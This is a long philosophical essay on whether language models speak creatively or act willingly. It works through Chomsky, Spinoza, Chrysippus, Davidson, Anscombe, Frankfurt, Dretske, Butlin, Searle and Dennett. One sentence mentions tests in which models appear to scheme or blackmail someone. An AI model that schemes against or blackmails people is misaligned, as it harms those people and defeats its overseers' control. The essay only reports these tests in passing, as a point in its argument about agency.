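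The author extends the argument to agent loops. A catalogue of eighteen agent designs includes some whose agents criticise their own plans, vote among themselves, or anticipate what a user wants. In every design, the author finds an agent serving identifiable human goals. An agent may act long after the human message, or respond to a camera rather than a message, but its actions still depend predictably on inputs. The author treats timers and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in the same way.

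An engineer might try to break this dependence by starting an agent from a random input or building some indeterminacy into it. The author replies that random action would not be enough. The agent would have to act independently of identifiable stimuli and also use language purposefully, in ways that other people judge appropriate. Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing supports the claim that random action is not enough, since a randomly drawn number is not a reason to say anything.

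The second half also requires people to judge the agent's words appropriate without treating the agent as an extension of themselves. This condition is harder to defend, because how the judges regard a speaker is a fact about the judges. If two people read the same reply and only one thinks of the model as her tool, the reply doesn't become creative for the other. The author needs to explain what it is about the model that makes it wrong for the other reader not to see it as a tool.

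### Spinoza's stone

Baruch Spinoza gave a different explanation of why people seem to act freely. In a letter of 1674, he imagines a stone flying through the air that becomes conscious of its effort to keep moving. Because it knows of nothing else, it believes that it is free and that it keeps moving only because it wants to. Spinoza thinks human freedom is the same illusion, since people are conscious of their desires but ignorant of what causes them. One of his examples is a drunk man who believes he freely says things that he will later wish he had kept to himself.

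The guest who mentioned her grandmother's hens may be in the stone's position. She knows that she wanted to tell the story, but perhaps a smell of straw had brought her grandmother to mind without her noticing. When observers cannot find a stimulus, there may still be one, or the cause may lie inside her, just as a dream may have causes in the sleeper's brain without any stimulus in the bedroom. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* reports that Chomsky treats "stimulus-free" as equivalent to "uncaused", and much of the argument depends on this equation. But observing that speech has no identifiable stimulus gives little support to the claim that it has no sufficient cause.

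The author replies that complexity alone cannot explain how a speaker, who could say any of indefinitely many things, regularly says one that her listener finds fitting. On the author's view, someone who appeals to hidden causes treats a conversation like leaves blowing in the wind, where many small forces produce a result too complicated to predict, but leaves do not settle into a sensible answer.

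This is a good reply to anyone who appeals only to complexity, but it does not answer someone who thinks the causes include the speaker's understanding of what she has heard. A chess program's moves suit the position on the board and also have sufficient causes, because its programmers made it sensitive to what matters in chess. The author could call this functional appropriateness too, since the programmers chose the goal, but the example still shows that an apt response can have a sufficient cause.

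Some neuroscientists propose to explain behaviour partly by what brain states mean to the animal. The author objects that such an account describes language use without explaining it, because it assumes that somebody is using language. The objection may hold against a particular theory, but it does not show that every causal explanation must fail, and the author allows in the preprint's discussion that scientists may one day explain ordinary speech.

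### An input can start a reply without settling it

Suppose a user sends a model a photograph of Chomsky's painting and asks for the model's opinion. The model may reply that the picture looks Dutch, that it is tilted, or that the colours would suit a small room. Someone who has seen only the photograph and the question can predict that the model will reply, but not which property of the picture it will mention. They can identify that property only once they read the reply, so Skinner's difficulty also arises for the model.

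*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* denies this on the ground that a model predictably produces output when it receives input, whatever the prompt's content. That shows only that the model has a prompted start, in the terms introduced earlier, while Chomsky's objection to Skinner was about the content of what is said. One can also predict with some confidence that a visitor will say something when a friend asks what she thinks of a painting.

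A model's output is a function of its input, but also of its weights and the random seed, so a defender would be only partly right to answer that the input settles the content too. Two models with different weights can give different replies to the same photograph. An engineer can find out a model's reply in advance by running a copy of its weights, but nobody has a copy of the visitor's brain. The contrast between a controlled machine and a free speaker may therefore reflect how much of each we can inspect.

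Defenders deny that people differ from models only because we know less about how people work. According to the preprint, even a complete map of the physiological processes in speaking and hearing would not explain how people use language. But nobody has such a map, so this claim is a prediction.

### Training and context as a speaker's history

The visitor who mentions the camping trip from months ago seems free of the painting partly because her past also contributes to what she says. A language model has something comparable to a past in its trained weights and in its context, which may run to hundreds of pages. If a user described a camping trip at the beginning of a long conversation and later sent a picture of a lake, the model might mention the trip, and the user's latest message alone would not explain the remark.

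The author would count the earlier pages as input, which is literally correct because they are sent again with every call. The visitor's memories are in her brain and do not have to come back through her eyes. But a defender who relies on this difference must explain why the record's location affects whether the remark is free. If the program kept the transcript in a memory inside the model, the model could produce the same words for the same reasons. The weights are a further difficulty for the defender, because they are already inside the model and are not part of the situation in which it speaks.

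Carchidi can point to a difference between the two histories. Developers train a chat model toward a specified goal, which is to give responses that users find helpful and that the developers consider ethical and legal. Carchidi holds that serving a goal is not enough to make human speech appropriate. He also cites the linguist Mark Baker, who doubts that children could learn to use language creatively. A child would have to learn how not to be an automaton, and Baker says nobody can specify what such a lesson would contain, so he tentatively concludes that the ability is innate.

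If Baker is right, training could not give a model what children already have. But his argument depends on the premise that nobody can specify the ability, and a child or a model might acquire an ability even if no teacher could put it into words. The purpose of the training also does not settle what the trained system does. Parents teach children to say "thank you" because they want polite children, but a grown woman can still thank someone because she is grateful. To find out whether a model has anything like her gratitude, one would have to examine the model as it is now.

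### A person who answers a question

Most conversation consists of replies. When a host asks his guest what she thinks of the wine, his question is clearly what prompts her answer. If an identifiable input is enough to make a reply uncreative, then her answer is uncreative, and so is every answer in Descartes' test.

Carchidi avoids this result by saying that local stimuli elicit speech without causing it. The host's question elicits the guest's opinion but does not determine what she says. This description of the guest is reasonable, but it also means that a speaker can depend on a prompt and still be free from the stimulus. A model's need for an input is therefore not enough by itself to show that its replies are stimulus-bound. The defender has to show that a prompt causes a model's reply in a way that a question does not cause a guest's.

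Carchidi argues that the guest differs from a model because she can decline to answer and can sometimes begin a conversation unasked, whereas a model does neither unless instructed to. The first difference raises the question about two-way powers again, since it depends on whether she could have stayed silent with everything else the same, and her answer gives no evidence about that. The second is easy to observe, but it is a fact about her general abilities, and it is not obvious why a conversation she began last week should make her apt answer tonight free.

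We also risk applying different standards to people and machines. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* counts images from a camera as an input that triggers an agent's actions. But a person with her eyes open takes in images and sounds all day. If any sensory input that comes before a machine's action counts as its controlling stimulus, then everything a waking person says has a controlling stimulus too.

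### What would count against the view

Chomsky's complaint about Skinner suggests an experiment. Researchers could show the same paintings to people and to models, and ask observers to predict in writing what each would remark on. The observers would know the earlier conversation but not the models' weights. If they predicted the models no better than the people, the claim that a model's controlling stimulus is easy to identify would be false for the content of its remarks. If they predicted the models much better, the claim would gain support, but researchers would have to check that the models were not simply dull, because dull people are also predictable. Neither Carchidi nor the preprint reports such a comparison.

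Better performance by models would not count against the view. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* would treat a new proof as productivity even if the model knew the proof to be correct. Similarly, in tests where models appear to scheme or blackmail someone, the author says that a model that acts against its instructions has malfunctioned and that its behavior is still a function of the test. The theory therefore fits both obedience and disobedience. This is consistent, but it means that nothing a model says in response to prompts could be evidence of creativity, although much of the evidence for human creativity is what people have said to one another.

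Carchidi accepts that one can imagine a machine which, once built, speaks aptly without prompts and without people correcting it to keep its words connected to reality. He therefore doesn't claim that no machine could be creative, which would be easier to refute. If a physiologist could predict someone's next sentences from her brain and surroundings, using a theory that also explained why those sentences suited the occasion, that would be strong evidence that human speech has sufficient causes. Whether such speech can still express a will would remain open, because compatibilists think it can.

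People with auto-activation deficit seldom speak unless someone addresses them, so their speech can test whether linguistic creativity requires the ability to start a conversation, without waiting for future science. If one of them gives a varied and fitting answer to a new question, a defender of that requirement must either deny that the answer is creative or accept that a speaker can be creative without this ability. Descartes could have accepted the latter, because his test required only a reply.

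## The view that a prompted act can be willed

If an answer can be a speaker's own even though someone asked for it, an act may be an agent's own even though someone requested it. Philosophers who defend this view judge whether an act is the agent's own by how the system produces it, or by what happens while it is under way, so an outside prompt doesn't rule it out.

Suppose a host says "close the window", and a guest willingly gets up and closes it. Elsewhere, a sleepwalker hears the same words and closes a window without waking. In a third house, a microphone picks up the words and switches on a motor that closes the window. All three windows would have stayed open without the words, but most people would say that only the guest closed the window willingly. The difference must therefore lie in something other than how the act started.

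### Chrysippus' cylinder

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, held that fate determines everything but that people still control what they do. His critics replied that if fate drives people to commit crimes, it is unjust to punish them. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius preserves his answer in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation). Someone who pushes a cylindrical stone on a steep slope starts it rolling, but it keeps rolling because of its shape. A cube given the same push might stay where it was. In the same way, fate sets things in motion, but each person's will and disposition govern what he does.

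Cicero's *On Fate*, available on Logic Museum, sets out an argument that every desire has an earlier cause, and that if this cause lies outside us, neither the desire nor the assent and action that follow from it are in our power. Chrysippus replied by distinguishing complete and principal causes, which are enough to bring about their effects, from auxiliary and proximate causes, which only help. He accepted that everything has earlier causes but said they are auxiliary, so we may have no power over them and still have power over the desire. On this view, the host's words prompt the guest, but whether she assents depends on what she is like, and a surly guest who heard the same words would stay in his chair.

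Cicero also warns against calling whatever comes before an event its cause. By that standard, he says, a well-dressed traveller would be the cause of his own robbery. The warning also applies to prompts, because the order of events does not establish how much of the act the request explains.

Cicero still thought that Chrysippus had failed, and that in trying to arbitrate between those who believed in necessity and those who believed in a free mind, he ended up supporting necessity against his will. The more important weakness here is that almost any machine passes the cylinder's test. The motor closes the window because of its own construction, and a motor wired the other way would open it. A language model also passes within a single reply, since models with different weights answer the same prompt differently. Chrysippus showed that something can be set in motion from outside while its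 own nature explains the rest, but he did not explain which natures include a will.

### Acting for a reason

Donald Davidson gave the best-known modern account of acting for a reason in 1963. An agent acts for a reason when she wants something, believes that a certain action would help to bring it about, and acts because of that desire and belief. The guest wants to oblige her host and believes that closing the window will oblige him. His request contributes by telling her what he wants. The same request makes the motor move without involving any desire or belief. Davidson later took intention to be the mark of action. As Butterfill explains in *Lecture 14*, this means that an event is an action if it stands in the right relation to an intention. Neither version requires the desire or intention to arise unprompted.

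The difficulty is the word "because". Suppose the guest wants so badly to please her host that the thought of crossing the room makes her giddy. She stumbles against the window and it slams shut. Her desire and belief caused the window to close, but she didn't close it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson discussed a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. A causal theorist has to say that the desire and belief must cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, concludes that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories and start from the idea that an agent controls what she does.

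To meet Davidson's requirement, a language model would need states that function as a desire and a belief and that together cause its output. This could happen within a single reply. If a model controls the windows of a house and its transcript mentions that the kitchen window is open, researchers could change the internal numbers that seem to record this to those for an open bedroom window, then see whether the model sends its command to the bedroom instead. If it did, it would have a state that guides its output much as a belief would, although it would remain open whether that state's intentionality is original or derived. A desire is harder to find, unless the trained tendency to be helpful counts as one.

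Deviant causal chains can also occur in an agent loop. The model might write such a long plan for closing the kitchen window that the controlling program crashes, and a safety mechanism then closes every window in the house. In that case, the plan caused the kitchen window to close, but the model did not carry it out.

In *Intention*, Anscombe holds that an action is intentional if "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, explains that the agent must be able to answer from her own point of view, although she need not have rehearsed the reasoning beforehand. The guest can answer that her host asked her to and that the room was getting cold, while the motor cannot answer at all. If someone wakes the sleepwalker and asks her, she will say that she didn't know she was doing it, and Anscombe holds that someone who says this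 rejects the question.

Anscombe discusses a case much like the guest's, in which a visitor hangs up his hat because his host told him to. She asks whether the host's words were the cause of the action or a reason for it, and compares the visitor with someone who turns round on hearing "Boo!" She doubts that there is a sharp line between cause and reason. We are more inclined to talk of a cause the more the act looks like a mere response, and of a reason the more the person takes the words to be significant. Obeying an order can therefore fall anywhere between being startled and making a considered decision.

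A chat model can easily produce an answer to "Why?", but the question normally arrives in a new call, so the model reads the transcript and composes an explanation, as a stranger with the same transcript could. Anscombe thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. A model comes closer to this when, in a single reply, it writes that it will close the window because the room is cold and then issues the command. The stated reason would also have to affect what the model does, which researchers could check by changing the relevant fact, as with refusals. One failure would not prove much, because people sometimes give false reasons for what they do.

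### Guidance during the movement

Harry Frankfurt objected to identifying actions by what came before them. In *The problem of action* (1988), an essay he first published in 1978, he asks what distinguishes what an agent does from what merely happens to him. Causal theorists answer by citing the movement's history. Frankfurt accepts that actions probably have causes, as other events do, but he denies that an action must by its nature have a particular kind of causal history. The guest who stumbled had a suitable desire beforehand, but Frankfurt would look at the stumble itself, during which she was not in control of her body.

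As Carter explains, Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when its course can adjust to make up for interference. The widening of a person's pupils when the light fades is purposive, but it isn't an action, because the person does not guide it. An action is a purposive movement that the agent guides.

Frankfurt's example of guidance is a driver whose car coasts downhill by gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or turns the wheel. He is still in control, because he is ready to intervene if necessary and can do so more or less effectively. If he fell asleep and the road happened to be straight, the car might follow exactly the same course at the same speed. The two journeys would differ only in whether he would have responded if, say, a sheep had wandered into the road. Whether the driver controls the car doesn't depend on how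 it started rolling, so he can be in control even if someone else released the handbrake.

A guest who closes a window at her host's prompting may need only one easy push. But she will push harder if the frame sticks, and stop if a cat jumps onto the sill. The host has finished speaking by then, and his prompt does not lessen her guidance of the movement. The sleepwalker is a harder case. She may steer round a chair, so her walk is purposive, but it is unclear whether she guides it or whether some process in her does, like the one that widens her pupils. A motor with a sensor that reverses it when it meets an obstacle also adjusts its course, and it is similarly unclear whether the whole system guides the movement or only a part of it.

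Frankfurt thought that animals as well as people can guide their behaviour. Butterfill reports that Frankfurt compared a spider scuttling across its web with a spider whose legs someone else is moving. The first spider is active and the second is passive, and Frankfurt thinks a theory of action should explain this difference using only concepts that apply to spiders. Butterfill raises the reply that some spiders may have intentions, giving the example of *Portia labiata*, which stalks other spiders. But he also quotes Denis Buehler's view that many animals flexibly control what they do without having intentions that involve concepts. If Buehler is right, a language model would not need humanlike reasons to guide its behaviour.

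A model can correct the course of its reply as it writes. It computes each token from everything written so far, so it can write a wrong figure and correct it two sentences later. Researchers could test for guidance by inserting an error halfway through a reply and checking whether the rest of the reply compensates for it. The model would be guiding only the text. It cannot guide the window within a single reply, because it receives no information about the window until the next call.

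An agent loop can bring the model such news, but whether the model then guides the window depends on when the loop calls it. Suppose the window takes ten seconds to close. If the loop calls the model only after the motor has stopped, the model has ordered the movement but cannot guide it. If the loop sends the window's position every second and accepts a command to stop, the model can intervene when a cat appears. Even then, the model differs from the coasting driver, who keeps watching the road, because it computes nothing between calls and relies on the program to call it again. The readiness to intervene therefore belongs to the loop as a whole, including its sensors. Training can make a model good at correcting mistakes, but it can't supply guidance in Frankfurt's sense, which must be present during the movement.

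Critics have found the account incomplete. *Die Natur der menschlichen Handlung in Bezug auf Frankfurts Handlungstheorie* argues that an action's nature includes the reasons that start it, the aim that directs it, and the guidance that carries it out. *The Guidance Theory of Action (2021)* criticizes the versions proposed by Frankfurt's successors and prefers Anscombe's approach. Neither criticism counts against the example of the guest, because her host's request gave her a reason to start and she can answer Anscombe's question.

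Guidance also connects with the power to refrain. In 1969 Frankfurt had argued that a person can be responsible for what she did even if she could not have done otherwise. For example, a device might have been ready to move the guest's arm if she hesitated, but she didn't hesitate and the device stayed idle. Di Nucci argues that examples of this kind conflict with the guidance account. One reason to think so is that if the device had moved her arm, she would not have been guiding it and so would not have acted, which means she did have an alternative to acting. Someone who thinks agency needs a two-way power could accept what Frankfurt says about guidance and still reject his conclusion about responsibility.

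### Triggering and structuring causes

Guidance does not explain why a system corrects its course in one direction and not another. Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps with this. A triggering cause makes a behaviour happen now, while a structuring cause made the system one that responds in that way. The host's words triggered the motor, which explains why the window closed just then. The electrician who wired the motor to the microphone is part of the structuring cause, which explains why the window closes when someone says those words. Chrysippus had contrasted the push with the stone's shape, and Dretske's distinction adds the question of how the stone got that shape.

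Dretske holds that a system's response is an action only if the system learned to respond that way. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) sets out the conditions. A type of internal state must correlate with a feature of the surroundings, and the system must learn to produce a certain output when in that state, partly because of that correlation. For example, a bird that pecks at things and finds the red ones good to eat will come to peck at red pellets. Its visual state now leads to pecking because that state has been a reliable sign of red pellets. According to Dretske, this is how the state comes to represent red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

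The guest learned as a child what "close the window" means, whereas the motor was wired by an electrician who had done the learning. But the sleepwalker learned the words just as the guest did, and if that learning explains why she goes to the window, she seems to satisfy Dretske's conditions, even though Anscombe's question excludes her. Anyone who thinks an act must be conscious to be willed will therefore find Dretske's conditions too weak, whatever their merits as an account of simpler action.

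For a language model, the prompt is a triggering cause and training is the main structuring cause. Dretske's requirement therefore concerns what happened in training, and no feature of a single reply could make up for the wrong kind of training. If the training was of the right kind, the model's dependence on a prompt would not be an objection, since the bird also waits for a pellet.

### Learning from the results of one's outputs

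Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too permissive, using the example of AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet assigns each category a probability for a given picture. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights. After many pictures, a pattern of activity leads to the answer "panda" because that pattern correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, but Butlin finds no goal that it pursues.

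He says AlexNet has no way to learn from the consequences of its outputs. The label gives the right answer for the picture just shown, and AlexNet's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. But in reinforcement learning, a system receives only a numerical reward after each output, and that output affects the situation it faces next. To do well, it has to learn which outputs lead to situations where it can get more reward.

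One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much total reward will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action that looks best there, and *γ* is a number, usually a little below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. In this example, a robot arm replaces the window motor and must lift a catch before it can push the window shut. The arm receives a reward of 1 when the window closes and 0 for everything else. Every estimate starts at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and the arm corrects each estimate by half the error.

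On its first success, the arm lifts the catch and learns nothing, because the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. It then pushes, receives a reward of 1, and raises its estimate for pushing an unlatched window to 0.5. The next time it lifts the catch, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate for lifting rises to 0.225. The arm comes to favour lifting the catch, which has never been rewarded by itself, because it makes the rewarded push possible. Butlin calls behaviour acquired in this way instrumental.

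On his view, an agent is something that has learned to produce outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. He uses this to separate goals from functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood, which it can do well or badly, but it has no goal. A whole system has a goal when one can explain its outputs by how they have tended to contribute to reward over a period of interaction with its environment.

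Butlin's view has two consequences for language models. First, fixed weights don't rule out agency. Engineers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough, and Butlin holds that it remains an agent afterwards because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. Second, a copy that had learned only to imitate the robot arm, from a list of situations and correct movements, would not be an agent on this view, even if it moved identically. Butlin accepts that agency therefore depends on history as well as present abilities. Someone who finds this implausible can object that both arms would lift the same catch when faced with the same window.

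Butlin denies that language models trained only to predict text are agents. During that training, the model's predictions don't affect which passage comes next, so it can't learn to exploit their effects. When people later use such a model to write whole paragraphs, each word becomes part of the next input, but the model never learned to choose words for their effect on later input.

Developers usually train chat models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding replies people judge to be good. Whether this satisfies Butlin's conditions depends on what counts as an output. If the output is the whole reply, the model gets a score and then faces an unrelated prompt. This resembles choosing among slot machines with different payouts, and Butlin says that systems built for such problems are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. If each token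 is an output, an early token changes the input for later ones, and training can reward the early token for what it made possible. Training inside an agent loop meets the conditions more clearly. If a model's command moves a window and the next input reports the window's position, the model can learn to lift the catch before trying to move the window. A model trained this way would already have goals when it received a later prompt, although the prompt would still determine when it acted on them.

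Other accounts rely more on what a system can do now. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model of their surroundings to search through possible futures are capable of what one may reasonably call action for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency. A language model might do this within a reply by comparing the results of closing the window and leaving it open. The comparison would have to determine which command the model sent, not just appear in the reply.

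### Whether thermostats have a will

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm. If someone opens a window, the thermostat compensates, so its behaviour is purposive by Frankfurt's definition. Critics can argue that a theory on which prompted acts are willed implies that thermostats have a will.

Davidson and Anscombe can exclude the thermostat because it has no reasons. Frankfurt can exclude it only by saying that nothing in it counts as an agent who guides its behaviour, and his definition of purposive behaviour does not explain why. Wong's distinction between two questions makes this gap clear. The first is whether a given piece of behaviour is something the system does or something that happens to it, and the second is whether the system can act at all. Frankfurt's contrast answers the first question for people and spiders, which most of us already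 take to be agents, but for an unfamiliar machine we have to answer the second question first.

Dretske excludes the thermostat because it has not learned anything, and he also wanted to exclude the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett asked why the link between a state and a behaviour must come from learning when evolution or a designer could set up the same link. Butlin grants that a full justification needs more argument, but suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information its designers put into it. But engineers could build a thermostat that learns by trial and error to start heating an hour early because the room is then warm when people wake up, and that thermostat would be an agent by Butlin's definition.

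Butlin can accept this result, because he is describing minimal agency and does not claim that every minimal agent makes plans or reflects on its motives. Chai and Railton replace a single boundary with seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning, that a system can have to different degrees. A light switch that responds to motion scores very low on them, and a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle scores somewhat higher. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, also reject a single threshold, partly because it gets in the way of studying what artificial systems do.

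Treating agency as a matter of degree makes the thermostat less of a problem, but it doesn't settle how much agency a will requires. The objection succeeds against anyone who equates willing with correcting a course. It doesn't support the view that a will must start its own acts, because the thermostat and the guest both wait for something to happen. They differ because the guest has reasons and understands what he or she is doing.

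### Goals that someone else supplies

A critic may accept that the guest and a language model both guide what they do, but object that the model's goal belongs to someone else. Wong attributes a similar view to Pär Ågerfalk, who holds that machines act on behalf of people and that their agency depends on human agency. Wong replies that a system would still be acting even if its agency depended on ours in some way. Similarly, a messenger acts when he walks to a house to deliver someone else's letter.

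A system can also work out for itself much of how to reach a goal that others gave it. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers at DeepMind decided that it should win, but it found its own ways of winning, some of them new to human experts, and it played better as the developers reduced the human input.

People would have few goals of their own if goals that came from outside them were not theirs. The guest dislikes cold because of evolution, and her parents taught her to oblige a host. Chrysippus took a similar view of character. According to Gellius, he held that people's faults are their own, even though nature forms some minds well and others badly, and lack of education makes the bad ones worse.

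A better test is what the agent does with the goal once she has it. The guest closes the window because she cares about her host's comfort, but if she smelled gas she would leave it open and tell him why, whereas the motor would close it regardless. A chat model may refuse in the same circumstances, and can do so within one reply. A refusal would show that the request does not simply become the model's goal, and that something in its training can outweigh the request.

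The critic can answer that the developers chose what would outweigh the request, but the guest's upbringing raises the same difficulty. A larger difference is that the guest will be cold if the window stays open and ill if the gas escapes, whereas nothing in the house can make a language model cold or ill. Enactivists consider that difference decisive. Butlin sets biological accounts of agency aside and holds that a history of learning from results is enough.

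## Whether a system at rest can have thoughts about things

An agent needs beliefs and desires to act for a reason, and every belief or desire is about something. Anyone who thinks a prompted act can be willed therefore has to say whether a system that acts only when prompted has beliefs and desires, and whether it still has them between prompts.

### What a sleeper keeps

A woman goes to bed intending to catch the 7.40 train to Leeds. An hour later she is in dreamless sleep, with no thoughts about anything. If her sister phones and asks whether she still intends to go, her husband can truthfully say yes. Her belief that the train leaves at 7.40 also lasts through the night.

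A sleeping brain is still active, however, and perhaps that activity sustains the belief. A better example is surgery to repair the aorta, in which surgeons sometimes cool the patient to around 20°C and stop the circulation, and the electrical activity of the cortex ceases. Patients usually wake with their memories intact. If the woman had this operation, few people would say that she had no beliefs for the half hour her cortex was inactive. The structure of her brain, including the connections between its cells, would last through the operation, as a language model's weights last while nothing runs. Inactivity alone therefore doesn't rule out intentionality, though weights may lack it for other reasons.

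### Searle's connection principle

The American philosopher John Searle accepted that sleepers have beliefs, but in 1990 he defended what he called the connection principle, that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious. The sleeper's belief about the train is mental because it could come to mind when she wakes. The fatty coating on her nerve fibres also helps her to think, but it isn't mental because it could never become a conscious thought. Searle compared unconscious beliefs to bleach in a bottle, which isn't bleaching anything but is called bleach because of what it would do if someone used it.

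Searle's argument starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. A man who has never heard of chemical formulas can want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O. Searle argued that no facts about the man's neurons or behaviour could fully settle whether he wants water or H₂O, and that the difference depends on his conscious point of view. But while the man sleeps, only the neurons are there. Searle concluded that the sleeping man's desire is for water, and not for H₂O, only because his neurons can produce a conscious desire for water.

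If Searle is right, whether a language model can have beliefs depends on whether anything conscious happens when someone prompts it, not on whether it waits for prompts. If something conscious does happen, its weights might hold beliefs between prompts, as a sleeping brain does. Otherwise, the model has no beliefs even while it is responding.

One can question the claim that only consciousness distinguishes the two desires. The man will go to a tap but ignore a bottle labelled "H₂O", so some state in him already responds differently to the two descriptions. Searle could answer that this behaviour is only evidence of how the man thinks of water. But Searle used the principle against Chomsky's claim that speakers unconsciously follow rules of grammar they could never become aware of, and it would also rule out many of the unconscious inferences that psychologists use to explain vision. Anyone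 who finds those explanations successful has a reason to reject the principle.

### A sleeper or a closed book

A railway timetable contains the departure time of the Leeds train but has no beliefs about it. Its figures have only derived intentionality, meaning that they are about the train because people use them that way. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in a conversation without having purposes of its own. On their description, an idle model would store information without having thoughts about anything.

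A file of weights is like a printed timetable in that it does nothing until a program runs it, just as the timetable does nothing until someone reads it. But the reader already understands trains, while the program only does arithmetic and could equally well run the weights of a chess model. If the running model works out that someone who lives twenty minutes from the station should leave by 7.20 to catch the 7.40 train, whatever it uses to do so must come from the weights or the prompt. In this respect the weights are more like a sleeping person's brain, because they help put a fact to use rather than merely display it.

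A sleeping person can still have an intention that she formed last night and that will get her out of bed. A model's weights contain no close counterpart to this. If a user and a model agree on a plan for the morning, the plan exists between calls only in the transcript, and if someone deletes the transcript, the model will not carry out the plan. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a written record can sometimes serve as memory, using the imagined case of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on their memories. If they are right, a transcript might preserve an intention, but the intention would belong to a system that includes the transcript and the program that supplies it, not to the model alone.

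### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument concerns what happens while a program is running. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in an English rulebook to find which shapes to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer, like him, has only rules for handling shapes. The answers have meaning for the people outside, but that meaning is derived. He thought that original intentionality depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack, and that giving the computer a robot's body would not supply them.

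Searle's Chinese room does nothing until a question arrives, but his argument doesn't depend on this. If he had a rule to pass out a remark about the weather every half hour, he would start conversations and still not understand them.

Critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But this answer assumes that he would know about any understanding inside him, which the critics can deny.

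The story also leaves out how the rulebook became so good. If the people who wrote it had spent years correcting it against events in China, some of its entries might track those events, even if the man using it didn't know this. The Chinese room is a strong argument against the view that rules for manipulating shapes are enough by themselves, but a weaker one against the view that an internal state can be about something because of how it came to be there.

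### Dennett's intentional stance

Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves without knowing anything about its circuits. She assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and asks what a sensible player would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that a system has beliefs and desires if the stance reliably predicts its behavior. On his view, the program wants to win while it waits for her move as much as while it calculates its own.

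Dennett denied that even human beings have original intentionality in Searle's sense. He imagined someone who wants to hibernate until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect his capsule for four hundred years. The robot must find energy, avoid dangers and form plans that its builder never thought of. Searle would say that its aims are derived from the builder's. But Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, argued that natural selection built people in much the same way, as machines that preserve genes. If the robot's aims are derived because it exists to serve someone else's purpose, ours are too.

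Searle could reply that genes have no purposes, so people have nothing to derive theirs from. This is a real difference between the two cases, but the robot case is still a reason to doubt that being built as a tool prevents a system from having aims of its own.

On Dennett's view, a prompt is one of the circumstances in which we predict what a system will do. Saying that a lift wants to take its passenger to the ground floor predicts nothing beyond the rule that it goes where the button sends it. A chat model responds suitably to a much greater variety of requests, and no rule that simple predicts its replies. Its dependence on prompts counts against its having beliefs only if that dependence leaves so little behaviour to explain that a simpler account works just as well.

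### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this comparison before raising a problem for it. They begin with a page about Shakespeare that falls into a faulty photocopier. Nobody meant to make the copies, but they still refer to Shakespeare because they are causally connected to words that a biographer wrote.

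Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes new sentences. To explain how a new sentence can have derived meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because the program took the words from human writing and preserved the sentence's structure. A program that picked words at random might also produce a sensible string, but only by luck, like wind shaping letters in sand. Language models reliably turn intelligible text into more intelligible text, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models' new sentences can inherit meaning from old ones.

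Reference is harder to explain when the model invents the name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give facts about him or her. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him that before. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, reports Steffen Koch's view that names in a model's replies refer through chains of communication that lead back to people who wrote the training text. Such a chain could explain how the model refers to Robespierre by his own name, but there is no chain for "Marion Starlight".

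The invented name may refer to Robespierre because the user intended it to refer to whomever the description fits. In reply, Lederman and Mahowald imagine that a program stringing words together at random happens to produce their request and feeds it to a model. Nobody intends anything by this prompt, but they judge that the name would still refer to Robespierre. If they are right, what a reply is about need not depend on a prompter, even though the reply needs a prompt to start. They find an appeal to the reader's intentions more promising, but a reader could also find meaning in marks made by the wind.

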